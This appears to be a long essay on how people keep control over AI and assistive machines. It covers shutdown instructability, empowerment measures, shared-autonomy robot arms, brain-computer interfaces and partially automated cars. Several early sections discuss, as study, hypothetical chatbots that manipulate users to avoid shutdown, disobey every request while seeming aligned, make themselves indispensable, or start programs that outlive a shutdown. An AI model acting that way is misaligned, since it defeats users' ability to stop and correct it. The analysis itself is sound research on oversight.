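The example is a chatbot whose makers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. D₁ is what the chatbot does before the user makes a request, such as trying to manipulate them. H is the user's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the chatbot's decision about whether to comply. S is what actually happens, where S = 0 means the chatbot has shut down. U is how well things turn out for the user, with zero as neutral.

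The model separates the decision to comply (D₂) from the shutdown itself (S) because either can happen without the other. A chatbot might agree to stop after starting other programs that keep running without it, and a user might shut the chatbot down even if it decides not to comply.

A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

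In words, if the user asks the machine to shut down, it certainly will. The "do" means that we imagine the user making the request, so the condition applies whether or not he would in fact have made it.

Obedience does not help a user who never makes the request because the machine has deceived him. The machine must also ensure that he is vigilant, which means that he asks for shutdown whenever he should. If U₀ is how things would turn out for him after a shutdown, and E is the expected value given the information he has, vigilance requires that:

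if E[U] < E[U₀], then H = 0

A vigilant user asks the machine to stop whenever letting it continue would, on average, be worse for him than stopping it. This depends on what the machine will actually do, not on what the user believes it will do, so a user who lets a harmful machine run because it has reassured him is not vigilant. A vigilant user may ask for shutdown more often than he needs to, and one who always asks for it is vigilant however little he knows. Better information lets him stay vigilant while asking less often.

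An obedient machine with a vigilant user could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The last condition, caution, rules this out:

E[U₀] ≥ 0

Shutting the machine down must not, on average, leave the user below the neutral level.

Together the three conditions guarantee that the user does not lose by having the machine. When continuing would be worse for him than stopping, he asks it to stop and it does, so he always does at least as well as he would after a shutdown. Caution keeps the value of a shutdown to him at or above zero.

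These conditions concern what the machine does, whereas corrigibility is partly about what it tries to do. This makes instructability easier to test, since nobody has to work out the machine's intentions. It also means that instructability depends on the person as well as the machine, so the same chatbot might be instructable for an attentive adult but not for a lonely child.

The conditions do not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a machine that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If that person gains on balance, he has no reason to ask for shutdown, so he can be vigilant even though the machine has manipulated him.

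### A chatbot that does the right thing by disobeying

An alternative to an instructable machine is a "shutdown aligned" one, which shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it, whether or not he asks. This is closer to the machine that fulfils wishes. Its main advantage is that nobody has to supervise it, whereas somebody has to watch an instructable machine constantly.

Every shutdown-instructable machine is also shutdown aligned, but some aligned machines are not instructable. The chatbot shows how this can happen. Talking is worth 1 to the half of its users who value the conversation and −1 to the half who don't, and shutting down is worth 0 to both.

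An honest chatbot leaves the user alone and does what he asks. A manipulative one confuses him until he asks for the opposite of what he wants, then does the opposite of what he asks.

| | User who values the conversation | User who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot: he asks it to | Keep talking | Shut down |
| Honest chatbot: it | Keeps talking (1) | Shuts down (0) |
| Manipulative chatbot: he asks it to | Shut down | Keep talking |
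| Manipulative chatbot: it | Keeps talking (1) | Shuts down (0) |

The two chatbots do the same thing for each user, and each is worth ½ on average. Both are shutdown aligned, but the manipulative one disobeys every request, so it is not instructable.

Now suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, so that obedience is worth 1 to them and disobedience −1. The honest chatbot always scores 1 and the manipulative one always scores −1. If the manipulative chatbot always shut down instead, it would do what its confused users asked half the time and average 0. Since −1 is worse than 0, the manipulative chatbot is obstructive. Carey and Everitt conclude that shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction.

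The example isolates something that many people care about to some degree, though it may seem rigged because few people care only about being obeyed. A more general result also supports it. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is obedient and keeps its user vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of mind that leaves his vigilance intact. The same argument that showed he could not lose by having the machine proves one direction. For the other, if a machine would disobey even one request, we can imagine a user who makes that request and for whom disobedience is as bad as we like, so that he would have been better off if the machine had shut down.

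The proviso about vigilance matters because if a user's new preferences also made him stop paying attention, even an obedient machine might go on doing things he no longer wanted. The proof also does not address whether the machine itself changed his mind, which is a separate problem.

### When an aligned machine has to listen

A defender of alignment could object that the manipulative chatbot is aligned only with what its users used to want. A better machine would detect that they now care about being obeyed, and would start to obey them. This seems right, but the machine needs some way to detect that change.

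Carey and Everitt have a theorem that helps the defender here. Under four conditions, a shutdown-aligned machine has to keep its user vigilant and do what he asks:

- it does not simply shut down every time
- its decision to shut down reliably works
- it is cautious
- it is unsure enough of the user's values that, whenever he may have asked for shutdown or failed to ask when he should have, it can't rule out that shutdown is what he needs

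The last condition matters most. A machine that must stop whenever stopping is better for the user, but can't determine by itself when that is, has to find out from him, so it must leave him able to give the right instruction. The manipulative chatbot doesn't need to do this because it has no such uncertainty. It has exact information about how it confused the user, so it can work out what he values by reversing what he says.

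The traveller's assistant is somewhere in between. After reading years of her messages, it may know that she prefers trains to coaches, and it can safely act on that preference without asking. It is much less likely to know whether she wants to spend a particular weekend in May with her sister. If it is aligned and aware of what it doesn't know, it will ask. So the defender can say that a good enough wish-fulfilling machine leaves people in control because it has to keep consulting them.

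This reply has two weaknesses. First, the theorem guarantees only a weaker form of instructability, in which the machine obeys the requests its user actually makes. It need not obey requests she would make only if she changed her mind, and non-obstruction depends on those. Second, the machine's uncertainty may not last. As it learns more about the user, it has less reason to consult her, so on this argument her control shrinks, whereas an obedient machine does what she says however well it knows her.

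### Counting a person's options

To protect people from a machine's mistaken guesses, some researchers would have it increase what people can do, without guessing their goals. They use a measure called empowerment, introduced by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, which is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates it with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if she never uses it, because she could reach more states of the world.

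When chance plays no part, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events they could bring about. Someone who can bring about four has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can bring about eight has 3.

Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a machine could assist people by increasing their empowerment, and Myers and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to language models that suggest text. Under some assumptions, its method amounts to training an assistant to write the parts where a person's choice of words would have little effect on what follows. In practice these are the predictable parts, which the method finds by using another language model to estimate how uncertain the next words are. A travel assistant built on this principle would fill in the railway's form and leave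 the choice of weekend to the traveller.

But a person can have many options and still be unable to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a machine that maximises empowerment can choose to give people influence over things that don't matter to them. Suppose one version of the robot arm reliably fetches either the cup or the phone, which gives its user 1 bit. Another can't pick anything up but can wave in 1,024 different patterns, which gives its user 10 bits and makes it the better arm by this measure.

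One might instead measure how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This excludes the waving arm, since an observer couldn't tell from its movements whether he wanted the cup or the phone. But an arm with crossed wires, which always brings the phone when he wants the cup and the cup when he wants the phone, would get a perfect score, because the observer can always tell what he wanted even though he never gets it.

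A measure by Heitzig and Potham avoids both problems. For each goal a person might have, it takes the probability that she would reach it if she tried and raises this to a fixed power. It then adds up the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. If the power is 2, a goal that she is certain to reach adds 1 to the sum, while two goals that she has an even chance of reaching add only ¼ each. The measure increases both when she can reach goals more reliably and when she can reach more of them, so it is close to the goal-based view of control with a wide choice of goals added. The choice of measure matters in practice. In simulations of simple random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three measures ranked the same situation as best about half the time.

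Helping one person can also take options away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a bystander whose actions could lead to many different outcomes. Once an assistant starts helping somebody else, all of the bystander's actions lead to the same outcome. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) responds to such problems with an objective that combines the power of many people fairly and over time. The objective also allows for people not always choosing well.

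None of these measures directly tests whether a person can correct the machine. An assistant could give the traveller a larger budget, more free weekends and a choice of forty destinations, and still refuse to be switched off. She would have no power over the assistant, even though she had a great deal of power to travel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their three measures would by itself be a safe goal for an AI system.

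### Putting control ahead of the task

Microsoft has drafted rules for its own AI models that give priority to correction. Its Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

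Microsoft's draft code of conduct runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The company has asked for comments on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

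Suppose the traveller has told her assistant to book a ticket but never to change her passwords. Her railway password has expired, and the assistant could reset it through her email. Under a rule like Microsoft's, it should report that it could not buy the ticket. On the goal-based view, this gives her less control over her weekend than if the assistant had reset the password. But if it broke her rules whenever a task seemed important enough, she could not rely on it to stop when she told it to.

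### Who can use a stop button?

The power to stop a machine gives a person little control if they can't tell when to use it. The driver in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 had working brakes. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the car was obedient but the driver was not vigilant, and the car's warnings had not made him so.

The problem is worse when a machine's work is hard to check. To keep people vigilant, Carey and Everitt suggest training a machine to spell out the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or using tools that examine a machine's internal workings to detect lies. Their definition requires the user to always be vigilant, so they expect some existing methods to fall short.

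Their definition also can't be used directly to design a machine. Whether a user should ask for shutdown depends on what is really good for him, so a designer would have to know his values to check that he is vigilant. A designer who knew those values could build a machine that acted on them, with much less need for instructions. Caution raises the same difficulty, though designers can partly avoid it by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. For example, the traveller's assistant could buy refundable tickets without knowing how she feels about her sister.

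Other people know when they want to press the button but depend on the machine too much to do it. Suppose the man with the robot arm lives alone and needs it to eat. He learns that the arm sends video of his kitchen to its maker, and he hates this, but he will go hungry if he switches the arm off. The arm would stop at once if he told it to. He is also vigilant, since he correctly judges that stopping it would be worse. The arm also passes the test of non-obstruction, because he is better off with it running than without it. Yet the maker can do almost anything to him that is less bad than going hungry.

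Only the test of caution detects the problem in this case, so caution matters more than the test of changing one's mind suggests. But whether the arm counts as cautious depends on where we set the neutral level. If that level is the life he had before he got the arm, and switching it off would return him to that life, the arm is cautious. If he dismissed his carer when the arm arrived, it is not cautious, because switching it off would leave him worse off than before.

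Some machines meet a need so basic that stopping them is always dangerous, even if nobody intended this. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network, where simply switching it off could do harm. They write that a shutdown would ideally end the machine's influence and responsibly return control to the user. For the man with the arm, this requires somebody or something else that can feed him, so a carer on call would give him more control over the arm than a second stop button.

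A person who can stop a machine may also still be unable to achieve much with it. A machine that switched itself off as soon as anyone turned it on would be perfectly instructable, provided that its absence did no harm, because it would obey every request to shut down and its user would never need to make one. If the robot arm worked like this, the man would be safe from it, but he still could not pick up the cup.

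## Who settles what the person wanted

A robotic arm's software must infer that the user wants the cup before the arm picks it up. If the software interprets a rough push of the joystick and acts on that interpretation, perhaps it has chosen the cup and the user has only given a hint. Whether that is right depends on how the software infers the user's goal from the push.

### From a push to a movement

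In shared autonomy, the software usually repeats four steps until the task ends. It reads the user's input, updates the probability of each goal he might have, works out its own command, and combines that command with his.

Suppose there are two cups on the table, one on the left and one on the right. The software revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In slightly simplified notation, the version in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) is:

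Pₜ(g) ∝ P(a_user | s, g) × Pₜ₋₁(g)

Here g is a goal, s is the current state of the arm and the table, and a_user is the user's command. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely someone with that goal would be to push the stick this way. The cups start at 50 per cent each. The user pushes left, and someone who wants the left cup is four times as likely to do that as someone who wants the right one. The odds for the left cup rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. A second such push would raise them to 16:1, or about 94 per cent.

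The software then computes a command. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), standard systems move the arm towards the most likely goal. Others average the commands for all the goals, weighted by each goal's probability. If the left cup is 80 per cent likely to be the goal, the arm moves mainly towards it, but the right cup still influences the movement.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula for the last step:

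a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

The number α sets the robot's share of the steering, from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. Many systems raise α as the software's confidence in its estimate of the user's goal increases.

Now suppose the user pushes right, (1, 0), while the robot's command is straight forward, (0, 1). If α is 0.75, the result is 0.75 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 0.75). The arm moves mostly forward, about 72 degrees away from the direction the user pushed.

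That angle shows how little he is steering at this moment, but he may still control where the arm ends up. If the cup he wants is straight ahead and his hand slipped, the arm has made a correction he would want.

### When the guess is wrong

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a dilemma that arises when a robot arm predicts one goal and its user steers towards another. If the arm treats the user's command as noise, it may move towards a goal he did not intend. But an arm that trusts every command doesn't correct for a shaky hand or an unreliable joystick, and leaves him with all the work.

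He can correct a wrong guess by pushing the other way, but he needs more pushes when the software has assigned that guess a higher probability. If the left cup stands at 80 per cent, one equally clear push to the right brings both cups to 50 per cent. If he had already pushed left three times, the odds would be 64 to 1 in favour of the left cup, and he would need three pushes to the right to make them even.

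In the meantime the arm may keep moving the wrong way. If he pushes right, the robot's command is to go left at the same speed, and α is 0.75, the arm moves left at half speed. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8 so that the user always has some control. At 0.8 the arm would still go left, at 60 per cent of full speed, and he could turn it round only if his pushes also lowered the software's confidence, and α with it.

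The starting probabilities can matter more than the pushes. Suppose he takes the left cup on most mornings, so the software starts with the left cup at 95 per cent. Today he wants the right cup and pushes right. The odds for the left cup fall from 19:1 to 19:4, which is still 83 per cent, and the arm heads left. The left cup remains slightly more likely after a second push, and the right cup becomes more likely only after a third. Until then his past choices outweigh his present one, even though the software has calculated correctly from the information it had.

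Pushing does not help if the software has no entry for what he wants. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that the robot considers only the goals on its list, so the user's real goal has to be among them. Suppose he wants to nudge the left cup aside to reach a napkin. If the list contains only "pick up the left cup" and "pick up the right cup", the software treats every push towards the napkin as evidence that he wants to pick up the left cup. The probabilities on the list always add up to 100 per cent, so the software can assign nearly all of that to a goal he never had.

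Interpretation alone doesn't take the choice away from him. If he would have pushed differently had he wanted the other cup, and the arm would have brought it, the software only measures his choice, as scales measure a parcel's weight. But the software, or whoever designed it, does decide to the extent that the list and the starting probabilities fix the result whatever he does. It also matters when the software stops responding to his pushes. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that commits to a goal once that goal's probability passes a threshold. A single push would settle the choice between the two cups at a threshold of 75 per cent, but he would have to push twice at 90 per cent.

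Designers can leave the user more control by having the robot help less while its estimate of the user's intention is uncertain. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports user studies in which the level of assistance averaged about 0.28 while the user's intention was ambiguous, and rose to about 0.74 as the software's confidence increased. If α were 0.28 in the earlier example, the arm would move only about 21 degrees away from the direction of the user's push.

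He also needs to know what the software has inferred, because otherwise he may not notice a mistake until the arm is well on its way. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues had 25 people use a joystick and a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling. The participants tried the arm without assistance, with assistance that didn't reveal the software's guess about their goal, and with assistance that revealed it on a screen or through headphones. Some versions gave only the most likely goal, and others gave several candidates with a confidence score for each. The same software made the guesses throughout.

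Revealing the guess brought the robot's inferred goal closer to the user's and reduced the number of corrections. Revealing all the probabilities did not consistently help further. For the simpler shelving task, 52 per cent of participants liked the full visual display best. For the more cluttered sorting task, 48 per cent preferred a single box around the likeliest object and only 16 per cent the full display. Only 8 per cent chose silent assistance for shelving, and 4 per cent for sorting. The experimenters told participants what to move and where, so the study tests how well people can get a goal across to a robot, but not what happens when they are still deciding what they want.

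### How much of the success was the user's?

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a device. The signals are often much less clear than a push on a joystick, so the software has to infer more of what the person wants.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested a brain-computer interface with an AI "copilot". According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people took part, three without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One program translated the recordings into movements, and another used those movements and a camera to infer what the person was trying to do.

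In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to designated positions on a table. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). In the same article, Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, says the AI reduces mental effort "without taking control away from the user". He also cautions that this was a proof of concept with a single patient, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life.

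The gains in speed don't support the remark about control. Comparing the man's results with and without the copilot shows that he needed it, but not how much the results depended on his intentions. To test that, an experimenter would have to leave the copilot running and replace his brain signals with random ones. If the blocks still ended up in the right places, his intentions contributed little. If the arm moved the wrong blocks, or none, the results depended on his intentions, even if the copilot did most of the moving.

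Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes a related comparison in which experimenters keep the decoded brain signals the same and vary only the assistance. They would also record how often users override the machine and test whether users still perform well with less help. Nagarajan warns that if the AI dominates an arm's path to its target, the score can improve while the user's agency and responsibility become unclear.

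Even a perfect experiment might not show what percentage of the credit the man deserves. The copilot may have done most of the steering, measured by the cursor's path. But it needs the man to tell it which target to aim for, because a random choice among eight would be right only one time in eight. In terms of Michon's levels, he can handle the strategic level almost alone while the copilot handles most of the operational one. Responsibility may divide in the same way, since he would not have chosen the arm's path if it knocked over a glass while reaching for the block he wanted.

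A system that keeps learning from its user can also learn from errors the user accepts. Imagine a man who communicates through an interface that completes his sentences. He wants to write "I'm not hungry yet", and the software offers "I'm not hungry". He accepts because correcting it is tiring, and his carer may take away his lunch. The software counts the acceptance as a success and offers similar completions sooner next time. He communicates faster, but his sentences are less and less what he meant.

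Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting", when a system adapts in a way that improves a short-term measure, such as speed or quick acceptance, but worsens something the user cares about more, such as whether the words are his. A system that was too eager from the start and never changed would be helping too much, but not overfitting. Nagarajan proposes this as a risk for researchers to test, not as an effect they have already measured. But any machine that learns wishes from behaviour has a weakness, because people accept things for reasons other than wanting them.

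### Thoughts that are not instructions

The closer an interface gets to a person's thoughts, the harder it becomes to tell a wish from an instruction. An employee who composes a rude email in her head does not want anyone to send it. People with paralysis may soon face this problem with interfaces that turn their thoughts into speech.

Most interfaces that restore speech require the user to try to speak, which is tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could imagine the words instead. The four participants had lost all or most of their intelligible speech through a stroke or the motor neurone disease ALS, and had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them used an interface that decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words,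 it got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26 and 54 per cent. All three preferred imagining the words to trying to say them, partly because it took less effort.

Imagined speech produced patterns of brain activity similar to those of attempted speech but weaker, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some imagined speech. Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, with no instruction about how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the participants counted, which suggests that the decoder was picking up their silent counting. When participants thought freely about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish,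 so the decoder could not read complete thoughts.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. For interfaces that rely on attempted speech, they trained the decoder on examples of imagined speech labelled as silence. This works because trying to speak produces distinct brain activity, even in a man who can move only his eyes. In tests on recorded data, the decoder largely ignored imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. For interfaces that rely on imagined speech, the user unlocks the decoder by thinking of a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had thought of the keyword in 79 of 80 trials.

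The attempted-speech safeguard requires the person to do something for each word, much as people ordinarily do when they say some of their thoughts and keep the rest to themselves, while the keyword safeguard marks only the start. Someone who unlocks the decoder to order lunch has to lock it again before it picks up an unkind thought about the waiter. It is also hard to know what one error in 80 trials would mean for a person who thinks in words all day. Still, both methods let the person decide which thoughts count as instructions, rather than leaving that to the decoder's guess about what she would like to say. A defender of steering could accept either, since the person does something, if only in her head, to turn a thought into an instruction.

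### What she wants now and what she would want

An AI assistant that manages someone's affairs must interpret much more than a push or a word. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) ask whether such an assistant should copy its user's current desires exactly or follow an idealised version of them (what she would want if she had more time and knowledge).

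Suppose the traveller always takes the Friday evening train to her sister's and always arrives exhausted. An assistant that copies her preferences books the Friday train again, a choice she could have predicted and can easily understand. But Kuilman and colleagues point out that such an assistant may miss changes in what she wants, or keep her in a poor routine. An assistant that idealises her preferences might book Saturday morning because it calculates that she would enjoy the weekend more. This may well be a better choice, but she will find it harder to tell a clever inference from a mistake.

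Kuilman and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. The traveller could question the assistant until she understands the choice, but that takes up time the assistant was supposed to save. Or she could accept that she doesn't fully understand it, which makes it harder for her to step in when something goes wrong. She might even go along with a bad choice because she assumes the assistant knows her better than she knows herself. In Carey and Everitt's terms, she would no longer be vigilant, even if the assistant obeyed her promptly.

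Copying her preferences requires interpretation too, because there are several kinds of preference. Kuilman and colleagues distinguish what a person says she prefers, what her behaviour reveals, and what she would do if she were rational and informed. The traveller may say she wants to save money but regularly buy expensive tickets, and she might switch to the slow train if she added up what she spends in a year. If the assistant's designer has decided which of these counts as her preference, the designer did part of the interpreting before the traveller used the assistant.

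The case for idealising is strongest when she has a settled aim and lacks only a fact. If she asks for the cheapest ticket and doesn't know that she qualifies for a discount, an assistant that applies the discount is carrying out her instruction. The case is weaker when the assistant has to weigh money against comfort on her behalf, and weakest when her reasons leave the choice open, because then even a fully informed version of her would have to choose. The assistant could instead give her the missing information. If it tells her that taking the slow train would have saved her £400 last year, she gets much of the benefit of idealisation and still draws the conclusion herself.

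An assistant may also give weight to what other people want. Kuilman and colleagues imagine one that leaves flights out of its user's travel options because other people's interests outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. They observe that such an assistant might be under meaningful human control without being under the user's control, since the theory requires only that somebody be in control.

### When does asking give the decision back?

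The obvious remedy is for the machine to ask. Nagarajan proposes that a brain-computer interface choose among three ways of helping. When the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, the interface acts. When it is moderately unsure, it shows how confident it is, offers ranked alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation. When it is very unsure, or a mistake could do serious harm, it asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, or hands control back. The choice also depends on how tired the user is and on the goals the user or a clinician has set.

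No single policy on when to ask suits every case. If questions did nothing but prevent mistakes, a machine should ask whenever the chance that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss a wrong guess would cause, is greater than the burden of asking. Suppose that fetching the wrong cup wastes 30 seconds and answering a question takes three. At 80 per cent confidence, acting without asking wastes six seconds on average, so the arm should ask. At 98 per cent, it wastes only 0.6 seconds, so the question would be a nuisance. With a non-refundable £90 ticket, even at 95 per cent confidence, the traveller would lose £4.50 on average, and avoiding that loss is worth a short message.

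This rule has two defects. First, the machine estimates its own chance of making a mistake, and its estimate will be too low if the person's real goal isn't on its list, which is when she most needs to be asked. Second, the rule treats asking only as a way to avoid errors. If the traveller thinks nobody should spend her money without asking, she has a reason to want the question even when the assistant is certain to guess right.

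The form of the question determines how much of the decision she gets back. A request for confirmation gives her a veto, but if she says no, the assistant still has to find out what she wants instead. A list of options lets her choose, but only among things the assistant has thought of, so it needs to include "something else". An open question, such as "What would you like to do this weekend?", leaves her the most to decide but saves her the least work. In each case, the assistant has to ask before it does something it can't undo, and she has to know enough to answer. If she approves everything because she is tired of being asked, the assistant is in practice deciding by itself again.

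For someone who answers through an unreliable interface, even a yes-or-no question can go wrong. Suppose the machine guesses his goal correctly nine times in ten and reads his "yes" or "no" correctly eight times in ten. If it acts without asking, it does the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time. If it asks first and acts only when it reads a "yes", it does the wrong thing 2 per cent of the time, but it also fails to act on a correct guess 18 per cent of the time, and he has to start again. The question is worth asking before the machine sends a message to his bank, but not before it changes the television channel.

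People can also decide for themselves when to hand over a task, which leaves the machine with less need to work out when to step in. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested this outside the body with clinicians who steer instruments through blood vessels by robot. Giving the AI more autonomy did not consistently improve their performance or their acceptance of the system. They particularly valued a mode that let them call on the AI for stretches they chose, and they used it most often near the beginning of the procedure. Collier and colleagues gave users of a robot arm similar power with a dial that sets α. Making such choices also takes effort, which may matter more to a paralysed user than to a surgeon.

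## Whether a passenger or a supervising driver controls an automated car

The clinicians who steered instruments by robot could hand the steering to the AI for a while and then take it back. On the view that control requires being able to take over, this ability kept them in control. That view is harder to apply to automated cars.

When a driver switches on Tesla's Autopilot on a motorway, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while he watches the road. He has a wheel and pedals, but he may not be able to use them in time, because at 110 km/h the car covers about 60 metres in two seconds. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little more than set a destination, change it or ask to stop. If control requires being able to take over, only the driver seems to have it.

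### Who is driving?

SAE International's standard scale of driving automation classifies systems partly by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that at levels 0 to 2 that person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and brakes. At levels 3 to 5 the person is not driving, although at level 3 they must take over when prompted. Tesla's Autopilot is at level 2, as is its more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), which also makes turns and crosses junctions. A taxi that needs no driver within a limited area is at level 4.

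*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the same scale in terms of control. Levels 1 and 2 are shared control, and level 3 is supervised autonomy. At levels 4 and 5 the system has full operational control, and people at most monitor it from a distance.

According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly.

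Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes being able to take control of a car from controlling it. Its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in a self-driving car and "in position to exercise control" of it, but is not controlling it. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed that offence.

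This protection covers how the car drives but not the condition or qualifications of the person in the seat, so a drunk user-in-charge can still break the law. It ends if the car issues a demand to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. Someone who climbs into the back seat, and so can no longer take over, keeps the legal duties of a user-in-charge until another person takes the role or the self-driving feature disengages.

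The Tesla driver gets none of this protection. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the Act's condition that a car does not count as driving itself if somebody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", so a person who has to watch the road is an ordinary driver.

The definition of a user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act became law in May 2024. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, the Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

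### What Tesla drivers report

The law expects the Tesla driver to stay ready to take over. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta to find out how far such drivers stay ready. The researchers left out four interviews that were in German. The interviews had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers searched the transcripts for evidence on its two conditions, tracking and tracing.

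For tracking, they looked at four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They asked whether each feature worked as Tesla describes it, and whether drivers trusted it and felt safe. Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both criteria in more than 80 per cent of the instances they found. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They saved some drivers from collisions but also missed debris on the road and reacted to obstacles that were not there.

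Drivers sometimes disliked what a feature did even when it worked as Tesla intended. One car stayed in its lane but passed so close to parked vehicles that its driver felt unsafe. In terms of the Delft theory, the car's behaviour reflected the manufacturer's reasons but not the driver's.

For tracing, the researchers treated the driver as the accountable person, because Tesla makes drivers accept that role before they use Autopilot. They took their criteria from Tesla's own instructions:

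| What Tesla asks of drivers | What drivers said |
|---|---|
| Keep both hands on the wheel | 39 described using both hands and 13 one hand; 16 said it depended on the system |
| Stay alert | 17 described watching their surroundings; 26 said their alertness depended on the system |
| Be ready to correct the car | 19 mentioned being ready at the wheel and 10 at the pedals; 28 said it depended on the system |
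| Keep control and responsibility | 19 agreed that they must |

Drivers were generally more watchful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more. Some looked at the scenery while using Autopilot on a quiet motorway. Some rested just enough weight on the wheel to register on its sensor, or jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Yet drivers accepted that they were responsible, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot for a crash. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control.

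The numbers in the table count the people who raised each point, so they don't measure how common it is among drivers. The researchers recruited through online Tesla groups, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. People may also have played down their inattention, and the researchers had no recordings from the cars to check their accounts against. These weaknesses probably make the drivers look more careful than Tesla drivers in general, so they don't undermine the finding that drivers' attention lapses.

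The conclusion about tracing is harder to accept, because the criteria mostly measure obedience to Tesla's rules. A driver may keep only one hand on the wheel yet understand the car well and accept full responsibility for it, or keep both hands on the wheel while daydreaming. The theory also allows somebody other than the driver, such as an engineer, to meet the tracing condition.

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, shows why the ability to take over matters to drivers. Drivers felt safe with the car's braking in 26 instances, including seven in which it did not brake as they wanted. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could override sudden braking. Like Frankfurt's coasting driver, this person was ready to intervene. But a driver who feels able to override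 the brakes may still not do so before the car behind gets too close.

### Tight and loose reins

A horse rider is a middle case between the supervising driver and the passenger. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a paper for NASA, gives the example of a cyclist hurrying through a crowded park, who has to stop whenever he needs to read his map. A mounted policeman can look around as he rides, because the horse avoids people and trees by itself.

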